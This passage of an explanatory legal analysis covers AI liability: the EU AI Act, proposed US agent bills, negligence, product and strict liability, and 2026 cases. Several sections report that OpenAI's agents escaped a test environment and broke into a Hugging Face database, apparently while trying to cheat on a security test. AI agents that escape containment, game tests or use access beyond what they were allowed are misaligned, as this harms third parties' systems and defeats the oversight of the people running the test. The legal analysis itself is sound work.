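The EU's AI Act covers many industries and classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. An EU hospital that ranked emergency patients with a system like the one in the running example would probably fall under its rules for high-risk uses.

The main duties belong to the "provider", usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Before doing so, the provider must assess the risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. It must also have a quality management system and register most systems of this kind in an EU database. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. Providers check their own compliance for many of the listed uses, but medical devices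 often need an outside assessor.

The hospital would be the "deployer". It would have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It would also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The law requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. But no rule limits how many decisions a person may oversee in an hour. A doctor with 12 seconds for each ranking clearly lacks the support she needs, yet the hospital and a regulator might disagree about whether 60 seconds would be enough.

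A system that changes its own scoring rule can keep learning without a new assessment if the provider described the changes in advance and had them assessed at the start. Otherwise, a substantial change requires a new assessment. But nobody foresaw the adjustment that gave patients on blood thinners a lower priority, so a provider could have described the learning process accurately without describing that dangerous result.

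Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But neither a provider nor a deployer has to show beforehand that it could pay a fine or compensate a victim. The law requires liability insurance from most of the outside bodies that assess AI systems, but not from providers or deployers.

It is too early to know how well these duties work. They were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

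### Registering AI agents

The United States has no comparable system for AI agents that shop, book travel or manage accounts. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would create one, on 21 July 2026. OpenAI disclosed the same day that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Warner cited the attack in support of his proposals.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would require companies that provide such agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before their agents could use special access points on large online platforms. The companies would certify that they meet duties to have their agents follow the user's instructions, protect the user's data, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, keep auditable records, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person.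 If a recognised outside body certified a provider, the FTC would presume that the provider complied unless someone showed otherwise.

Registration would connect each agent to a company that the FTC could penalise or remove from the register. Technical standards would let a platform check an agent's identity, whether its provider is registered and whether its user has authorised it. *AI AGENT Act*, a summary of the bill from Senator Mark Warner's office, calls the intended behaviour "fiduciary-like", meaning the agent should be as loyal as someone who manages another person's money.

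The bill leaves open the harder question of who pays. Suppose a user asks her agent for a good hotel in New York and it books a room for $1,400 a night. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle whether the booking binds her, or how the user, hotel, platform and provider should share the loss. Neither the law firm nor Warner's office mentions any requirement that providers hold insurance or a minimum amount of money.

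The register would also miss some agents. The bill is written for agents that have their own access to a platform, and it doesn't deal with agents that take over a user's browser and act as the user. Registering shopping agents also wouldn't have done much to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because those agents had escaped from a test and weren't acting for any consumer. The bill was still before a Senate committee when Davis Wright Tremaine described it.

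### Do any of these rules test fitness?

Each of these laws relies on List's backup, a person or company that answers for the machine. None requires anyone to assess whether the machine itself meets Pettit's and List's conditions of fitness. The laws differ in how much vetting of the answerable party they require.

| Rule | Who answers | Check on character or judgment | Money required beforehand |
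|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Self-driving entity or licensed operator | Good repute | Good financial standing |
| California's rules for driverless cars | Manufacturer | Mainly its record with the regulator | $5 million |
| UK Senior Managers regime | Named manager | Honesty, integrity and reputation | Sound personal finances, but no fixed sum |
| EU AI Act | Provider and deployer | None, though providers need a quality management system | None |
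| AI AGENT Act (proposed) | Provider of the agent | Certified duties of loyalty and care | None mentioned |

The Senior Managers regime comes closest to testing whether someone is fit to be held responsible. The person it assesses is already a moral agent, and the regulator checks that she is honest and competent. Her statement of responsibilities also makes it harder for her to say that a problem was someone else's job. But the regime assesses people one at a time, and a bank whose managers are all honest may still ignore internal warnings.

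Britain's rules for self-driving entities assess the company's competence and repute. Competence covers part of what Pettit means by knowledge and control. Repute is a weaker substitute for moral judgment, because it mostly shows whether a company has already been caught doing wrong, and a new company has no record. California's $5 million requirement shows only that somebody can pay. The EU's rules test the product and the procedures behind it more thoroughly than the company's character.

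Shipping law deals more with how a company handles warnings. Partly because of the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety management code in 1993, which became compulsory for passenger ships on international voyages in 1998. A shipping company now needs a certificate of compliance before it may operate such ships. It must also appoint someone on shore with direct access to the highest level of management, so that a captain's warning can reach the people who can act on it.

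This is closer to Pettit's idea of a conversable company than anything in the newer AI laws. Britain could include a similar requirement in the safety management systems that the Department for Transport is considering for self-driving entities. A company could still appoint such a person and ignore her, so inspectors would also need to check how it handles real warnings.

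## Who is liable once an automated decision has done harm?

Most AI systems can go into use before anyone has agreed to answer for them. People harmed by such a system have to sue under general rules on liability for negligence, defective products, employees and dangerous activities. Prosecutors have to use criminal laws written for human offenders. These rules require proof that can be hard to obtain when the agent is autonomous.

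### What a victim has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a victim must usually show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The hospital clearly owed a duty to the woman who died waiting for the scanner. But its board, its staff and the developer all took reasonable care, so her family would lose. If the developer had been careless and hidden it, the family would have a good claim but would need the developer's test records to prove it.

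Under product liability, the victim has to show that a product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. It isn't obvious that the hospital's system was defective, since it saves four more lives a year than the doctors it replaced. Many American courts would ask whether the developer could reasonably have used a safer design, which is close to asking whether the developer was careless.

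Liability is even harder to assign when a system keeps learning. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after taking in new data, so its maker can argue that the product was sound when sold. Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product, although in Garcia v. Character.AI an American court let a product liability claim over a chatbot go ahead.

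Employers usually have to pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This is called vicarious liability, and it can apply even when the employee disobeyed orders. In an 1862 English case, a bus company had to pay after its driver cut across a rival's bus and overturned it, although the company had forbidden its drivers to obstruct other buses.

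The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it. A company is bound by the contracts its human agents sign. If using AI agents freed it from such obligations, it would have a reason to replace its staff with them.

An employer pays for a wrong its employee committed, but software can't commit a legal wrong because it owes nobody a duty. A court could instead ask whether a human employee who did the same thing would have been negligent. This test is very close to the comparison in List's definition of a responsibility gap. A doctor who ignored the blood thinners would have been negligent, so the hospital would have to pay the family even though nobody there was to blame.

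Strict liability requires only that the defendant's activity caused the harm. It traditionally covers activities such as blasting and keeping wild animals. English and American courts traditionally held a dog's owner strictly liable only if he already knew the dog was dangerous. Courts rarely extend strict liability to new activities, so most victims of AI systems would need a new law to claim under it.

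Harvard researchers Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain want to revive the medieval law on animals for AI. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) explains that they classify systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. They compare New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips, to a Pomeranian. They compare a system that ranks emergency patients to a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but has an owner who can pay for the harm it does.

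### Crimes without a criminal

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how an AI agent could commit a crime by hiring people through an online labour platform. Suppose a collector asks an agent to get him a rare book cheaply, and the agent pays a courier to fetch one from a house whose owner never agreed to sell it. The courier thinks he is picking up a purchase.

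Criminal law normally treats such a courier as an innocent agent and convicts whoever sent him. Here, software sent him, and in law software has no mind that could be guilty. The collector wanted only a bargain and the developer had never heard of the book, so no one is guilty of theft, although what happened was very like one.

Krook would close this gap partly by making users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for some harms to the public. The state would then have someone to punish, but courts could also convict a courier who had no good reason to be suspicious. Danaher feared this kind of injustice when he wrote about the retribution gap.

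### Can a company blame its machine?

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page of the site ruled out applying for the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund him.

In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

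The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case was easy. Air Canada could have checked the chatbot's answers against its own policy, so not checking them was ordinary carelessness.

A German court went further in June 2026, when it held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. Google argued that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. As Schneier reports, the court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". If the machine's words are the company's words, there is no separate agent to blame, and it doesn't matter how the machine produced them.

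Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for the product if it stands. Tests found errors in about 10% of the summaries, and Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. If every search produced a summary, about 16,000 wrong summaries would appear every second. The true number must be lower, because not every search produces one, and most errors harm nobody. The court's reasoning also works better for words than for actions, since it is more natural to say that a company publishes what its software writes than that it breaks into every computer its software breaks into.

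### How a Florida jury divided the fault

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. He dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

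The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

The result is very different from that of the Tempe crash, where only the person behind the wheel was held criminally responsible. A civil jury can find both the driver and the manufacturer at fault. But the percentages it assigns are used to divide the damages, not to measure blame. Because they have to add up to 100, a responsibility gap would not show up in them.

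### California's ban on the excuse

California has passed a law against the argument that the tribunal rejected in Moffatt's case. Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

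The law removes an excuse but doesn't create a new kind of liability. The victim still has to prove negligence, a defect or whatever else her claim requires. Defendants may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether someone else was at fault.

Under AB 316, the developer in the hospital case could not argue that the system was responsible for the death because it had changed its own scoring rule. But the developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the dangerous change, which was Matthias's main argument. The law is most useful against a careless company that wants to blame its machine.

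### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to City & State PA (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. They were supposed to be isolated, but they reached the internet and broke into a Hugging Face production database. According to Farrar, they were trying to cheat on a security test.

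Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, summarises the state's allegations. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. The company also told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint lists earlier cases involving RubyGems, a software repository, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

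Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued first, filing a complaint against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. The complaint relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" enters a computer system or causes someone else to (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents, not the company, did the hacking. It has also asked the court to prevent further attacks (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

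LASST's use of AB 316 faces two obstacles. AB 316 refers to harm to the plaintiff, but the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, so LASST may have to show that it was itself harmed. LASST must also prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and AB 316 doesn't help with that. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of knowing that hundreds of agents were out of control, but OpenAI could have known that without knowing that they were inside another company's database.

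California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November on grounds that don't require the state to show that anyone at the company wanted to hack Hugging Face. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or rights, and of misleading people about its testing, which would break the state's Unfair Competition Law. It wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, the surrender of profits, and a court order to stop the harm.

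Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. This is a weak defence to a charge of carelessness, because a well-known danger is easier to foresee. The reply may show that nobody yet knows how to contain such agents reliably, but that raises the question of whether OpenAI should have run the test with so little monitoring, or at all.

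The older rules would also fit the attack better than they fit the hospital. OpenAI's agents used forbidden means to pursue the task it had given them, much like the bus driver in 1862. If OpenAI already knew that its agents sometimes escaped, it resembles the owner of a dog that has bitten before. Product liability is less promising, because it usually applies to products that a company has put on the market, and these models were still being tested.

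If the state can prove its allegations, OpenAI is to blame and there is no responsibility gap, no matter how independently the agents acted. Both cases are at an early stage.

### Hacking law and intent

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that by 13 October nobody had brought criminal charges over the attack. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that the Act assumes a human intended the break-in.

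American federal courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits for it at work. But no one at OpenAI appears to have meant to break into Hugging Face. Some courts have combined what different employees knew to establish what a company knew, but they would find it much harder to construct an intention that no employee had.

Even if the agents had something like an intention, it has no legal effect. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a federal appeals court ruling under which an AI agent can't violate hacking law, though the person behind it might.

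*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This is almost a legal version of List's definition. For criminal punishment, the attack on Hugging Face probably comes close to what Weil describes. For compensation, the risk that no one is liable is greater when the developer has been careful, because a careless developer can be sued for negligence.

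### Europe's new rules for defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, victims generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company and must wait for the national law.

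A victim must show a defect, an injury and a link between them, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. The directive makes each of the three easier to show. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. In judging defectiveness, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. A maker that still controls the software can't escape liability by arguing that the product was safe when it left the factory.

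This would help the dead woman's family, but the developer would still have a defence. In most cases, a maker isn't liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect. The standard is the best knowledge available anywhere, so the developer would have to show that nobody could have found the defect, not just that its own engineers had missed it.

The directive also leaves out many kinds of harm. People can claim compensation under it for death, injury, and damage to their property or personal data. Companies can't claim under it, and neither can a person wrongly refused a loan by a credit-scoring system.

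In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered such cases. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault led to the AI system's harmful output. Supporters said victims couldn't otherwise trace a mistake through an opaque system. Critics thought the directive duplicated the revised product rules and would add to companies' legal burdens. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. Victims whom the product rules don't cover therefore depend on national law.

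### American proposals

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products throughout the United States. Victims could sue developers for careless design, poor warnings, broken promises or unreasonably dangerous defects. They would still have to prove that the system caused the harm, though according to the website PolicyRisk, courts could infer a defect from some kinds of incident.

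The hospital would normally be liable only if it had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* describes an exception. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the hospital could have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money. This protects victims from the judgment-proof firms discussed earlier and gives hospitals a reason to buy from solvent suppliers, but it is hard on a hospital that had no way to inspect the software.

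The sponsors say the bill would make safety a priority for developers without preventing innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that it would set back American AI and the economy. Bexis (2025), on a blog about drug and medical device law, objects that the bill's opening findings seem to rely on lawsuits over chatbots in which no court had yet found anyone liable. This criticism of the findings is fair, but legislators don't need a court judgment to decide who should bear a risk.

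Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have also proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals directly with the problem of intent. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, it would amend the hacking law to cover two groups:

- **Operators** would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- **Developers** would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking and didn't take reasonable measures to prevent it.

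Both could face criminal charges as well as lawsuits, and Murphy has said that executives might go to prison. Advanced models are now so good at hacking that almost any leading developer should know what its agents can do. Liability would therefore usually depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

This would allow prosecutors to charge a careless developer even if nobody at the company intended a break-in. The objection is that it comes close to criminalizing ordinary carelessness, which criminal law usually punishes only when someone dies or the danger is grave. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

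Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which she released as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, would go further on compensation. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm. Stanciuc explains that a developer would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care.

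The CLAIM Act comes closest of the American bills to covering the hospital's case, where everyone was careful. Its supporters can argue that the developer profits from the agent and is in the best position to make it safer. But the developer of a general-purpose agent doesn't choose its tasks. If a hospital used a shopping agent to rank emergency patients, it would be strange to make only the developer pay. Da Silva's objection to liability without blame also applies here.

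### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has written model bills for legislators to adopt. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes one that would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophes. These include events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, cause at least $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure.

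The institute argues that the law already treats blasting and toxic chemicals this way, and that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a laboratory they can't access. Its bill would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Hospitals and other deployers would be exempt, and developers couldn't use contracts to pass the cost on to them. Like AB 316, the bill would bar the defence that the AI acted on its own.

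The thresholds protect small firms but produce odd results. If a model killed 99 people and did no other damage on the list, their families would have to prove negligence or a defect, but if it killed 100, none of the families would have to. Strict liability may also be least effective in the worst catastrophes, because even a large company might be unable to pay for them. The institute's summary doesn't mention compulsory insurance.

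A Future of Life Institute (2026) companion bill covers smaller harms through product liability. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else has altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and deployers could all be liable, each in proportion to its contribution.

The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of these reforms, because existing law handles it awkwardly:

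| Reform | Status in early December 2026 | What makes a company liable | Would it cover a similar attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products sold after 9 December | A defective product | Probably not, since the models weren't on the market and companies can't claim |
| AI LEAD Act | US Senate bill | Careless design, poor warnings, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Perhaps, if a model under test counts as a product |
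| AI Agent Accountability Act | US Senate bill | For developers, a lack of reasonable safeguards against hacking | Yes, if the safeguards were inadequate |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft in the US House | Harm by its agent, even if it took care | Probably |
| Model bill on catastrophes | Not a bill before Congress | Harm above a high threshold | Probably not, because the damage was too small |

### Lawsuits instead of rules

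The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules.

There is a reasonable case for relying on liability instead of rules set in advance. A regulator has to guess which precautions will matter, while a company that expects to pay for harm can use what it knows about its own models. Careful firms also avoid the cost of rules aimed at careless ones. Some existing legal claims may cover more than the hacking law does. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*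 (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the grounds.

But the threat of a lawsuit works only if the law makes someone liable, and Weil doubts that it always does. LawAI, a legal research institute, told US senators that existing law would work well in some respects but might punish the wrong parties or leave victims without compensation. It added that courts may be slow to respond because they can decide only the cases in front of them. Victims also have to know who harmed them. OpenAI has had to warn dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some of those organisations might never have found out otherwise.

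The administration hasn't relied on lawsuits alone. In October its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. Some senators want more. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block dangerous models, and override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, Californians could lose AB 316 in exchange for a federal duty that helps them only if a developer was careless.

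### Agents without an owner

All these claims need a person or company to sue. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that California's suit doesn't help with agents that have no owner. OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the state knew whom to sue. The state would have had no defendant if the same agents had been paying for their own servers.

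In the Harvard researchers' scheme, a dangerous system that nobody controls counts as a wolf. Medieval England hunted wolves rather than looking for their owners. The equivalent for AI would be to shut such systems down, which might prevent further harm but wouldn't compensate people already harmed. Legal personhood for AI would give victims a defendant to sue, but with the drawbacks described earlier. A compensation fund would be a simpler way to pay victims.

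Another approach is to keep the company that released the system liable. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophes, a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download would remain strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or modified version. This would give victims someone to sue even if they never find out who was running the copy.

The bill could also discourage companies from publishing models at all. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, which they say strengthen cyber defences and make AI more transparent. The bill isn't a ban, but a company that can't recall a model or see who is using it may consider five years of unlimited liability too great a risk. After the five years, victims of an ownerless copy would again have to prove that its developer had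 been careless.
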